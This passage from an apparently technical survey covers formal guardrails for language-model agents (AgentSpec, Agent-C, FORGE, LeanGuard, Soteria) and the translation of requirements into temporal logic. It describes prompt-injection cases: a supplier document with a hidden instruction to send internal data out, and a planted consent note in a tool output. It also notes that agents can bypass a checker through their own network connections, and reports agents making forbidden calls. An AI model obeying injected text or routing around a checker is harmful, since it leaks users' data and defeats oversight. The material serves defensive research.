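A shield needs a model of how the environment responds to each action. Nobody has such a model for a language-model agent that answers customers and reads web pages, since a customer may write anything. But the agent has an advantage over the robot because its actions already come in separate, clearly marked pieces.

An agent acts through tool calls, each consisting of a tool's name and its arguments, such as `send_email(to, body)`. The language model writes the call as text in a fixed format. A separate program reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats. The call has no outside effect until that program runs the tool, so engineers can insert a check just before it does. The check works the same way whether the call resulted from a user's request, a model error or someone tricking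 the model.

Some predicates are also easier to ground for language-model agents than for robots. A program can tell whether an agent is cancelling reservation RES123 just by comparing the tool's name and its argument with two strings, whereas an engineer deciding whether a robot "enters" a corridor has to choose a part of its body and trust a sensor. Other predicates, such as "this file is sensitive" or "the customer has agreed", are as hard to define as "being moved" was for beds.

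The rule languages for agents differ mainly in what a rule can refer to. Some rules concern only the proposed call and the current situation, while others also refer to earlier calls or information that may have influenced the call.

### Rules about a single call

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a language in which every rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In their example, a user asks an assistant to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son and gets money regularly, so the transfer should go through. But the user may later have a colleague called Bob as well. The rule is:

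```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check
    !is_to_family_member
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". If the agent tries to transfer money to somebody outside the family, the program pauses and asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, run a different action, or make the language model re-examine its next action. Re-examination is the weakest of these options because it returns the decision to a language model.

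The rule is short because a programmer has to define `is_to_family_member` elsewhere. If the definition compares only first names, the colleague will get the money.

Wang and colleagues wrote rules for agents that run code, simulated household robots and self-driving cars. The rules stopped more than 90% of the risky code, all the hazardous household actions and all the traffic violations in the tested scenarios, and checking the rules took milliseconds. These are good results, but the benchmarks contain known kinds of danger (25 types of vulnerability for code), and writing rules for those is easier than anticipating what an agent might do in ordinary use.

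### Rules about the order of calls

A shop's agent must identify a customer before it looks up an order. The lookup call is the same whether or not it has done so, so the checker must also examine the earlier steps. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a customer wants to return a digital camera and gives an order number. The agent looked up the order and revealed its details without identifying the customer, even though a second language model was supervising it.

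Their own system, Agent-C, has a language for such rules. With simpler names, the one for this case is roughly:

```
before(
  order_details(id=o), True,
  s: find_user(email=e),
  output(s) != "not found" &&
  state(owner(o)) == output(s)
)
```

`True` means the rule applies to every order. Before the agent looks up order o, it must have searched for a customer by email address. The search must have found someone, and that person must own the order. Without the last condition, customers could identify themselves correctly and then read other people's orders. The function `state` reads the shop's records directly, so the rule doesn't depend on what the customer or the agent has written.

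Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists" to ordinary logical connectives. In outline, this rule becomes

$$\forall t\,\big(details(t,o) \rightarrow \exists t' < t:\; search(t') \wedge output(t') = owner(o)\big)$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are positions in the trace. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace so far and asks a solver whether the formula can still be true. If not, the call never runs.

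The solver runs while the model is generating its output. If engineers have access to the model's probabilities for each next piece of text, Agent-C can delete a forbidden call and sample another from the same point. Companies that offer models over the internet usually don't provide all these probabilities, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again from the beginning, which uses more computation. If the model keeps proposing forbidden calls, Agent-C eventually gives it an error message.

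The language also has `after` rules, such as one requiring an agent that opens a file to close it later. These are liveness properties, so Agent-C checks them when the model tries to end the session. If a file is still open, Agent-C records that the session ended with an error but doesn't close the file.

A precise rule can still be looser than the policy behind it. One shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. Kamath and colleagues write this as a condition that the payment method either matches the original or has "gift_card" in its name. The gift card part of the condition doesn't check whose card it is.

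### Rules about what influenced a call

Sometimes neither the call nor the order of earlier calls shows whether an action is safe. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary to the user. Somebody has hidden an instruction in the document telling the agent to send internal data to an outside address. This attack, called prompt injection, can work because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. The agent reads the document, opens an internal file and tries to email an outsider.

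Palumbo and colleagues want to prevent this with a rule that the agent may not email an outsider if the email depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. A ban on all outside email would also prevent it, but would block a lot of ordinary work.

Their system, FORGE, records every message, tool call and tool result as an event. It connects each event to the later events that it may have influenced, which produces a graph. The rules are in Datalog and look much like the answer set programs for the robot:

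```
tainted(E)    :- untrusted_input(E).
tainted(E)    :- depends_on(E,F), tainted(F).
has_secret(E) :- sensitive_input(E).
has_secret(E) :- depends_on(E,F), has_secret(F).
deny(A)       :- external_send(A), tainted(A), has_secret(A).
```

The second and fourth rules are recursive, meaning each defines a predicate partly in terms of itself. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event.

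Let v3 be the text of the supplier's document, v5 the contents of the internal file and v6 the attempted email. When the agent proposes the email, FORGE has these facts:

```
untrusted_input(v3).
sensitive_input(v5).
external_send(v6).
depends_on(v6,v3).
depends_on(v6,v5).
```

The verdict follows in five steps:

1. v3 is untrusted input, so the first rule gives tainted(v3).
2. v6 depends on v3, so the second rule gives tainted(v6).
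3. v5 is sensitive input, so the third rule gives has_secret(v5).
4. v6 depends on v5, so the fourth rule gives has_secret(v6).
5. v6 is an external send, is tainted and has a secret, so the last rule gives deny(v6).

FORGE then blocks the email and tells the agent why.

Recursion matters more when the influence is indirect. Suppose a second agent had read the supplier's document and passed on only a summary, s. The facts would then include depends_on(s,v3) and depends_on(v6,s) instead of depends_on(v6,v3). The second rule would apply twice, first giving tainted(s) and then tainted(v6), so FORGE would still deny the email. A language without recursion would need a separate rule for each number of intermediate steps.

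If the agent had never opened the internal file, nothing would produce has_secret(v6), and the email could go out. The rule also lets a user send a confidential contract to an outside lawyer, as long as the agent has read nothing untrusted. It would also let the agent send the contract to the wrong lawyer by mistake, because it only protects against outsiders who use the agent to steal data. Preventing other leaks requires additional rules.

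FORGE can't detect which parts of the input a language model used, so it treats the model's output as depending on all of it. Once the agent has read both the supplier's document and the internal file, the rule blocks any email to an outsider, even one that says "Thanks, see you on Tuesday".

FORGE allows "not" only where no predicate depends on its own negation, to keep Datalog's guarantee of one definite answer. This rules out programs like the one with "go" and "wait". If the rules derive both "allow" and "deny" for the same action, FORGE denies it.

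### Complete interception and faithful facts

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action the rules deny will never run, on two conditions. FORGE must intercept every relevant action before it has an effect, and the facts it gives to the rules must correctly describe the events, their dependencies and the people involved.

The first condition fails if the agent has another way to act. FORGE intercepts calls made through an agent's normal tool system and common web libraries. If the agent can run a program that opens its own network connection, FORGE may never receive the action to check.

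The second condition fails if, for example, nobody has marked the supplier's folder as untrusted. The fact untrusted_input(v3) is then missing and the email goes out. As with the robot and its broken camera, the author of a rule can choose which way it fails:

```
deny(A) :- protected_call(A), not has_approval(A).
```

FORGE blocks an action when a required fact is missing. In one experiment, five cooperating agents assessed the side effects of drugs, and each needed approval before querying an official database of drug labels. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. All 15 final answers were correct in both conditions.

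*LEANGUARD*, published by Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues in November 2026, describes LeanGuard, a system that takes approvals from outside the conversation because an approval is of little use if the agent can create it. In the paper's main example, a customer wants to exchange an item, and a tool's output contains a planted note saying that the customer has agreed to pay the difference with a particular gift card. LeanGuard never treats such text as evidence. It denies the agent's call because the shop's records don't list the card under the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange on a separate screen. Each confirmation is valid for one exact call and can be used only once.

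In the experiments, another language model simulated the confirmation screen, and it sometimes produced confirmations it shouldn't have. The facts were then wrong, although LeanGuard applied the rules to them correctly.

### Proving that the checker is correct

Even with faithful facts, a mistake in the checking program could let a forbidden call through. LeanGuard's policies and its checker are both written in Lean, a language in which people can write programs and prove theorems about them. A policy has three kinds of rules: permits, requirements and prohibitions. LeanGuard admits a call $c$ exactly when

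$$\bigvee_{p} p(c)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{r} r(c)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{f} \neg f(c)\;\wedge\;\text{no rule ended in an error}$$

LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one permit $p$ applies, every relevant requirement $r$ holds and no prohibition $f$ applies. A broad permit therefore can't cancel a requirement, the way one did in the university's enrolment rules. Under the formula's last condition, LeanGuard also denies a call if a rule depends on data that is missing or garbled, such as an order's status.

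The rules can refer to the past with three operators. "Previous" and "once" work much like the past operators in the German traffic rules, and "since" means that a condition has held since some event. Each can be limited to a single order or customer, so a policy can require that the agent has read an order before changing that same order.

Sankar and colleagues prove that, for every policy and every history, the checker admits a call only if the call satisfies the policy's meaning in temporal logic. Lean checks the proof once, when an engineer builds the policy, so the proof doesn't slow down individual calls. But the theorem takes the policy as given. The 45 rules in the policies for a shop, an airline and a telephone company cover only the parts of the companies' written policies that a program can enforce on tool calls.

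### Proving that a plan is safe before it starts

A checker that considers one tool call at a time may block an agent halfway through a task, after the agent has done something irreversible. In *SOTERIA*, also published in November, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) describe a system that makes the agent write a plan and verifies it before any tool runs.

Soteria uses two kinds of specification. A tool contract states what must be true before a call and what will be true afterwards. A payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and promise a confirmation number. A policy specification concerns the whole trace. For example, an airline won't cancel a reservation if the passenger has already taken one of the flights:

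$$\forall c: Cancel.\;\; \exists c': NoFlown.\;\; c' \prec c \,\wedge\, c'.rid = c.rid \,\wedge\, c'.r = true$$

Every call $c$ that cancels a reservation must come after a call $c'$ that checks for flights already taken. The two calls must have the same reservation number, $rid$, and the result of the check, $r$, must be that no flights had been taken.

The model writes its plan as a short program with branches. In one example, the plan looks up a reservation and cancels it if the customer made it within the last 24 hours. Soteria translates the plan and the specifications into logical conditions for Dafny, an automatic verifier, which checks every path through the plan. It rejects this plan because one path reaches the cancellation without first confirming that no flights have been taken. The model then gets an explanation and tries again, up to eight times.

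Soteria can also check rules about what an agent must do later. One set of tasks requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. This is also a liveness property, so a monitor can't determine at the time of the write whether the agent will comply, but a verifier can reject a plan in which some path ends before the agent reads the file back.

The proof assumes that the tools behave as their contracts specify, and the agent may depart from its plan, so Soteria also checks every tool call as it happens. When Soteria blocks a call, the agent can use the remaining steps of the plan as a guide for how to continue.

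### Whether agents still finish their tasks

Researchers also measure how often these agents finish their work, as they do with the household agents. Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. The agent succeeds if the company's database ends up in the right state.

On τ-bench, Agent-C raised GPT-5's conformance to the rules from 83.7% to 100%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 77.4% to 100%. Full conformance follows from the design, because calls that break the rules don't run. The increase in tasks completed within the rules is more informative. GPT-5's completion rate rose from 66.1% to 70.6%, and Claude's from 71.8% to 75.2%.

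Palumbo and colleagues found a similar effect with FORGE on τ²-bench. They ran three models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, four times each, with and without FORGE. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model. In those 33, success rose by 31 percentage points, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement on these tasks. If an agent cancels a booking that it should have left alone, the database ends up wrong and the task fails, so blocking the cancellation can turn a failure into a success. GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5% on the airline tasks, but Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

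FORGE had a much higher price on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool outputs contain planted instructions. Palumbo and colleagues ran a GPT-4o agent on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks, five times each. In all the versions below, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool outputs:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | User's task completed during an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
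|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Language model chooses which tools to allow | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, rules about each action | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |
| FORGE, rules about the whole context | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |

The policy in the last row blocks any consequential call, even a harmless one, once the agent has read something untrusted. The policy above it checks whether the user requested the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. This policy lets the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks and stops almost as many attacks, but it still prevents about a quarter of the ordinary tasks that the agent completes with the reminder alone.

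Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five small models from the Qwen family, which attempted 278 tasks from τ²-bench once in each condition. The unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, and the guarded agents made none. When LeanGuard told an agent only that its call hadn't run, task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9%. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9%, a difference from the unguarded agents that could be due to chance. The agents still rarely recovered. Even with hints, they later satisfied the missing requirement and carried out the action in only 9.1% of cases, compared with 5.5% without them. (Many of the blocked actions were ones that no agent should have carried out.)

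LeanGuard can also search for a corrected version of a blocked call and prove that the policy allows it. When Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 denials caused by wrong arguments, LeanGuard found corrections for 88, usually in about two milliseconds. Most of these corrections changed a refund to go to the original payment method. The agents never received the corrections, so it isn't yet known whether they would help.

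In a separate security benchmark, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of attacks in the agent's instructions from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of attacks hidden in tool outputs from 22.3% to 3.8%. The success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because Sankar and colleagues had given the agents permission to read data but not to change it. The telephone company's tasks are a fairer test, since few of them require any changes. On those tasks, legitimate success stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of attacks in the agent's instructions fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The attacks that still succeeded across the benchmark didn't need a tool call that changed anything. They did harm through what the agent wrote, such as a wrong amount for a customer's bill, which a checker for tool calls doesn't cover.

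The largest reported gains come from Soteria, by He and colleagues. They ran it with four models on 207 tasks, including the airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, and found no violations of its specifications. Every other method they tried led to a violation in at least 7% of tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88.0% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% for the best alternative. On the retail tasks it completed 90.4%, compared with 46.5%.

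There are reasons to be cautious about these gains. Without a guardrail, Opus 4.6 completed only 53.5% of the retail tasks in this study. The older Opus 4.5 averaged 88.4% on the retail tasks in Palumbo and colleagues' experiment, and a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 83.3% in Sankar and colleagues'. The low reasoning setting that He and colleagues used may explain part of the difference, but the low baseline left Soteria unusually large room for improvement. They also corrected some specifications and added missing ones while examining the results. On a third set of tasks, involving files and documents, Opus 4.6 completed 18.6% with Soteria and 30.2% without a guardrail, although most of the tasks completed without one included a violation.

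The plans alone did little to prevent violations. A test with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks had 13 violations with unverified plans, 10 with verified plans, and 12 when a library of ready-made procedures was added. Only checking each call reduced the number to zero. Planning also costs money. An airline task with Opus 4.6 cost about 80 cents with Soteria and 32 cents without it.

### The verifier tax

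*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from tests of two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted the tasks in three setups: with direct tool calls, with a planner and a general checker, and with a planner and a checker that also had the company's policy. Running each task three times in each setup produced 2,970 episodes. A program searched the records for violations, such as changing a booking without the customer's confirmation.

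For GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, the checker blocked 94.1% of the calls that it should have blocked. Yet in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of their tasks both correctly and without a violation:

| Model and domain | Safe success, no checker | Unsafe success, no checker | Safe success, policy checker | Unsafe success, policy checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
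| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 21.2% | 0.6% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 28.0% | 4.7% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

The 94.1% is a share of proposed calls, whereas the table shows shares of whole tasks, and one violation makes a task unsafe. If each forbidden call had an independent 5.9% chance of getting through, an agent that tried ten of them would get at least one through about 46% of the time. Agents also reached unsafe outcomes in ways the checker didn't flag as violations. After a blocked call, they rarely found a safe way to finish. In the airline tasks with the policy checker, GPT-OSS-20B went on to complete the task about 21% of the time.

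The "tax" in the title is the extra computation. The versions with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) as the agents that called tools directly.

The checker was the same language model as the agent, prompted to look for violations. It had no formal rules, so the study doesn't show that such rules don't work. If the checker rejected three attempts in a row, the program accepted the last one anyway, but this happened in only 28 episodes. The study also doesn't show that checking made safe success rarer, since the rate was already between 0% and 2.6% without a checker. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might recover better from a blocked call. The gains on the airline tasks where FORGE intervened suggest that they do, though FORGE also gave the agents clearer reasons.

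Estimates of how often agents break the rules vary widely. The program used by Sah and colleagues found a violation in at least 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes, while Sankar and colleagues found forbidden calls that changed data in only 28 of 1,390 unguarded episodes (2%). The second figure is a minimum, because Sankar and colleagues couldn't check afterwards whether customers had given their consent. The studies also used different models and versions of the benchmark, but much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted as a violation.

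### How reliable the evidence is

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for language-model agents. The researchers searched six databases in May 2026 for work published since 2022 and included 38 studies. One person originally selected the studies. Three of the researchers later repeated the search, screened the results independently and mostly agreed with one another.

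Dantas and colleagues then graded nine of the field's main claims with GRADE, a system from medicine for rating how certain a body of evidence is. Two claims were rated "moderate" and the other seven "very low", the bottom grade, which means the true figure is likely to be substantially different from the reported one. This grading was lenient by GRADE's own standards, because they started each claim at "high" and marked it down for weaknesses, whereas studies without random assignment normally start at "low".

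One of the seven claims is that runtime rules achieve 100% conformance. It rests on the studies of Agent-C and AgentSpec, which cover a few narrow domains. A low grade for this claim reflects uncertainty about whether a checker would intercept every call and have accurate facts outside a benchmark, and whether agents would still be useful there. It doesn't cast much doubt on the logic that a forbidden call won't run if the checker meets both conditions.

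The verifier tax also received a rating of "very low", because it comes from one study of one benchmark and has not been independently replicated. Dantas and colleagues describe the claim as enforcement reducing the rate of safe success, but in the table, no version with the policy checker did worse than the version without one.

LeanGuard and Soteria appeared after the search, but they don't settle these questions because each team wrote its own rules and measured violations against them. Dantas and colleagues recommend that several laboratories independently run the same tasks in settings closer to real use and publish their specifications with the results.

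## Turning requirements in ordinary language into formal constraints

The airline and shop rules in these studies began as ordinary sentences in a company's policy, and somebody had to translate them. A translation can go wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose the hospital relaxes its rule for the delivery robot:

> Do not enter a corridor while a bed is being moved, unless staff allow it.

For corridor b, let $enter$ be true at a step when the robot goes in, $bed$ when someone is moving a bed there, and $allow$ when a member of staff presses a permission button. Two engineers might translate the sentence like this:

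$$A:\quad G\big((enter \wedge bed) \rightarrow allow\big)$$
$$B:\quad \neg(enter \wedge bed)\;W\;allow$$

Formula A means that if the robot ever enters while a bed is there, someone must be pressing the button at that step. Formula B uses the weak until, $W$, which logicians also call "unless", so it looks like the more literal translation. The two formulas disagree about this trace:

| Step | Bed in b? | Button pressed? | Robot enters? |
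|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes |

Under A, the robot breaks the rule at step 2, because the nurse has already let go of the button. Under B, it never breaks the rule, because the first press permanently cancels the restriction. The robot may then drive in front of the second bed at step 4, and in front of every bed after that.

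The hospital probably meant neither. A permission should last until the bed it was given for has gone:

$$C:\quad G\big((enter \wedge bed) \rightarrow (bed\;S\;allow)\big)$$

Here $S$ is "since", so $bed\;S\;allow$ means that someone pressed the button at this step or an earlier one, and a bed has been in the corridor at every step after that. Formula C permits the entry at step 2 and forbids the one at step 4.

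All three formulas are syntactically valid and a monitor could enforce any of them, but the formulas alone don't show which one captures what the hospital wanted. Even C leaves some questions open, such as whether one press allows two entries. The English sentence, read literally, bans the robot from every corridor while anyone is moving a bed anywhere in the building.

### English with a fixed meaning

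One remedy is to restrict the English. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) accepts sentences in a language called FRETISH, in which each kind of information has a fixed place. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, list the fields in order: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", probability, timing and response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic automatically. Formula A would look roughly like this, with `!` for "not":

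```
Whenever bed & !allow Robot shall immediately satisfy !enter
```

The writer still has to know what the words mean in FRETISH. Chakraborty and colleagues worked on a robot that helps people get dressed, and one of its requirements is to stop if it loses track of the user:

```
Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped
```

With shorter names, FRET's translation is

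$$G\big((\neg lost \wedge X\,lost) \rightarrow X\,stopped\big) \wedge (lost \rightarrow stopped)$$

"Upon" refers to the step at which a condition becomes true. If the robot must be still upon losing track of the user, the formula lets it move again at the next step, even if it still can't track the user. "Whenever" would keep it still for as long as tracking is lost. According to *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025), "before" a mode means strictly before the mode first holds. A rule for the time "before a bed is moved" would therefore stop applying permanently once the day's first bed started moving.

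Much of the work is finding out what the original sentences meant. Chakraborty and colleagues started with 146 requirements from a hazard analysis of the dressing robot. Translating them took ten weeks, including about ten hours of questions to an expert on the robot. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five ticks of the system's clock in another, and "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. These numbers came from the expert's experience in the laboratory.

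They also split requirements that contained several duties. One that recommended tracking the user's position, alerting the user at a boundary "and/or" providing an emergency stop became three. One of the three was identical to a requirement from a different hazard. After the splitting and merging, 117 distinct requirements remained.

At least one merger lost a requirement. The robot had to listen for the user's voice while playing a spoken message, and it had to stop the message if the user spoke. Both requirements were translated into the same formula, which requires the robot to stop the message once it detects speech. A robot with its microphone switched off would satisfy that formula without listening for the user.

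*FRETting about Requirements* (2021) describes how engineers used FRET for an aircraft engine controller. They found FRETISH clearer than ordinary English, and found FRET useful because it made them think about what each requirement meant. But FRETISH has no "for all" or "there exists", so it can't directly express a rule about every robot, corridor and bed.

SLEEC rules are a similar idea for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. A rule has a trigger, a response and any number of "unless" clauses, each with its own response. The bed rule might look roughly like this:

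```
when AtCorridor and bedMoving then Wait
  unless staffAllow then Enter
  unless patientInDanger then Wait
```

If several "unless" clauses apply, the last one takes priority (*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, 2026). In this version, the robot waits if the patient is in danger, even if staff have allowed it to proceed. Swapping the last two lines would let staff overrule that. Ethicists, lawyers and future users can discuss such a choice without reading any logic. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives the rules an exact logical meaning, so that ordinary solvers can reason about them.

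### Language models that translate and ask

A language model can translate the original sentence into a formula, so no one has to learn FRETISH. In *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), the model breaks the sentence into phrases and shows the user a small formula for each. The user can correct one phrase and run the translation again, which is easier than repairing a long formula. The tool runs the model several times, displays the most common answer and offers the others in a menu.

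Their first example resembles the bed rule. Two grants, $g_0$ and $g_1$, must not hold "at the same time until it is allowed", and the tool translates this as

$$G\big(\neg(g_0 \wedge g_1)\;U\;a\big)$$

Cosler and colleagues count this as correct, but the formula is equivalent to $G((g_0 \wedge g_1) \rightarrow a) \wedge G\,F\,a$. The first half has the same form as formula A. The second half requires someone to give permission infinitely often, which few people would read into the English. This requirement arises because $U$, unlike $W$, is true only if its right-hand side eventually holds.

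Other ambiguities make no difference to the resulting constraint. Cosler and colleagues give "a holds until b holds or always a holds" as an example of a sentence that needs a person to decide where the brackets go. But the two possible readings, $(a\,U\,b) \vee G\,a$ and $a\,U\,(b \vee G\,a)$, are true of exactly the same traces. A program can check this, so there is no need to ask the user.

To test the tool, Cosler and colleagues asked five experts for sentences that would be hard to translate and received 36. Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022, translated 44.4% of them correctly before any help from a user. Newer models do better. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), current models with a few examples in the prompt reached or approached a perfect score on 11 of 15 requirements. The study still recommends that a person check complex "if…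 then" requirements.

Later tools ask for clarification before settling on a formula. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes vagueness, where information is missing ("soon"), from ambiguity, where a sentence has at least two plausible readings. The system first asks for the missing information. It then writes several candidate formulas, translates them back into English, and compares them with the original sentence to decide what to ask next. For the bed rule, a good question would be "If a nurse gives permission and then lets go of the button, may the robot still enter?" Human evaluators judged that the system clarified 93.8% of the defective requirements.

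A good question doesn't guarantee a good formula. In the main example of Fang and colleagues, if signal $x_1$ exceeds 0.2 between 10 and 150 seconds, signal $x_2$ must decrease for the next 30 seconds. The system asks how much it should decrease and when the 30 seconds begin. The user answers 0.5, and the first time that $x_1$ exceeds 0.2. The final formula is

$$F_{[10,150]}(x_1 > 0.2) \rightarrow G_{[0,30]}(x_2 < 0.5)$$

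The questions were sensible, but the last translation step did not preserve the answers. If $x_1$ first exceeds 0.2 after 100 seconds, this formula checks $x_2$ during the first 30 seconds, long before $x_1$ crosses that threshold. It also requires $x_2$ to stay below 0.5 instead of falling by 0.5.

Models can also get the vocabulary wrong. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tests whether models can write formulas using only the predicates defined for a given system. GPT-4o (2024) produced valid syntax 67.4% of the time but the right meaning only 8.3% of the time, mainly because it used the wrong names or made up new ones. A monitor can't evaluate an invented predicate because no sensor supplies its value.

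### Planetarium, then and now

The best-known measurement of the gap between valid and correct translations comes from planning software, where the standard input format is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file describes the possible actions, and a problem file lists the objects, starting state and goal. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could write the problem file from an English description. The tasks involved stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

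Earlier studies had often counted a translation as correct if a planner could solve it, but a planner can also solve the wrong problem, such as building a tower in the wrong order. Zuo and colleagues instead turned each problem file into a graph of objects and facts, added any facts that the goal implied, and checked whether the graph matched that of the reference answer, allowing for different object names. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% were syntactically valid and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% described the intended problem. A common mistake was to declare types for the objects, as many published versions of these tasks do, although the domain file in the prompt had none.

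Models have improved enormously since then:

| Model | Problems tested | Matched the intended problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | full test set | 24.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B, after training on the task (2024) | full test set | 34.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 59 | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 60 | 96.7%, or 100% after automatic repair |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 300 | 79.7% |

The GPT-5.5 and Opus results are from Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*. The Sonnet result is from Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*. They found that the English text contradicted the reference answer in 58 of their 300 problems. Sonnet solved 239 of the other 242, so its overall score understates its accuracy. The fault affects half of all the floor-tile problems,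 or 3,086 texts, about a fifth of the full test set. That is too few to explain most of GPT-4o's errors in 2024. Rosa and colleagues' sample probably contained few or no faulty texts, since Opus matched every reference answer after repair.

The gap has therefore almost closed on these three simple kinds of task. Dantas and colleagues still cite the 2024 range of 24.8% to 34.2% as evidence that specification is the bottleneck for safe agents, but newer models score higher. Models can also translate most short informal goals correctly. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals written by video game testers, and each model translated more than 92% correctly.

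Models still have trouble with harder formats. Rosa and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on problems in which actions have durations or numerical quantities matter. Between 93% and 100% of the files passed every automatic check, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference exactly, though a file can differ from the reference and still be right. Vaccarino and colleagues also tested Sonnet on 110 problems that mostly involved minimizing or maximizing a quantity, such as cost. It got 40.4% right on the first attempt, although many of the failures were programs that didn't run.

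Apart from the faulty ones, Planetarium's texts also have a definite meaning. The hospital's sentence could mean A, B or C, so even a better translator would have to ask which one was intended.

### Learning a formula from examples

People who can't write a formula, or can't agree on how to word a requirement, may still be able to sort behaviour into good and bad. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) defines the learning problem as finding a formula $\varphi$ in linear temporal logic that is true of every trace in a set $P$ of good traces and false of every trace in a set $N$ of bad ones. If no trace is in both sets, there is always a useless solution that just lists the differences between each good trace and each bad one, so learners usually look for the smallest formula that fits. ATLAS, the tool built by Zhang and colleagues, treats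 the formula's structure as the unknown and uses a MaxSAT solver to search for a formula that classifies every trace correctly.

Suppose someone labels three short traces for the hospital robot. Each has one step at which something happens, and after that all three predicates stay false:

| Trace | Robot enters? | Bed in b? | Button pressed? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | good |
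| 2 | no | yes | no | good |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | bad |

The smallest formula that fits is $\neg(enter \wedge bed)$. It has no "always" in it, so it covers only the first step of a trace and allows the robot to do anything later. ATLAS lets the user restrict the form of the answer, for example to $G\varphi$ where $\varphi$ contains no temporal operators. The smallest answer then becomes

$$G\,\neg(enter \wedge bed)$$

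This formula forbids the robot to pass a bed even with permission. Formulas A, B and C fit the three traces just as well but allow the robot to pass with permission. The traces don't show which formula is right, because nobody presses the button in any of them. The learner picks the strict formula only because it is shorter.

If someone labelled as good a fourth trace, in which the robot enters past a bed while a nurse is pressing the button, that would rule out the strict formula, but A, B and C would all still fit. To separate A from C, someone would have to think of a trace in which the nurse lets go of the button first. With three predicates there are $8^{10}$ possible traces of ten steps, or more than a billion, so people can label only a tiny fraction. Inductive logic programming has the same difficulty when it learns constraints from examples.

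Restricting the form of the formula can make up for some of the missing examples. Zhang and colleagues describe a program in which two processes share a resource. Given a sample run, an existing learner could return a formula that only states where one process begins. This is true of every run, so the user learns almost nothing from it. When they instead asked ATLAS for an "always" formula that mentions the shared part of the program as much as possible, it returned the rule that the two processes are never in that part at once, though the analyst had to know roughly what kind of rule to look for.

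Demonstrations by people are even less informative about safety, because they usually contain only good behaviour. Watanabe and colleagues, whose underwater robot learns its missions from demonstrations, apply a separate safety constraint throughout learning. The learned automaton then never includes behaviour that the constraint forbids, such as touching a coral reef, but somebody has to write the constraint before learning begins.

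### Checking a specification before using it

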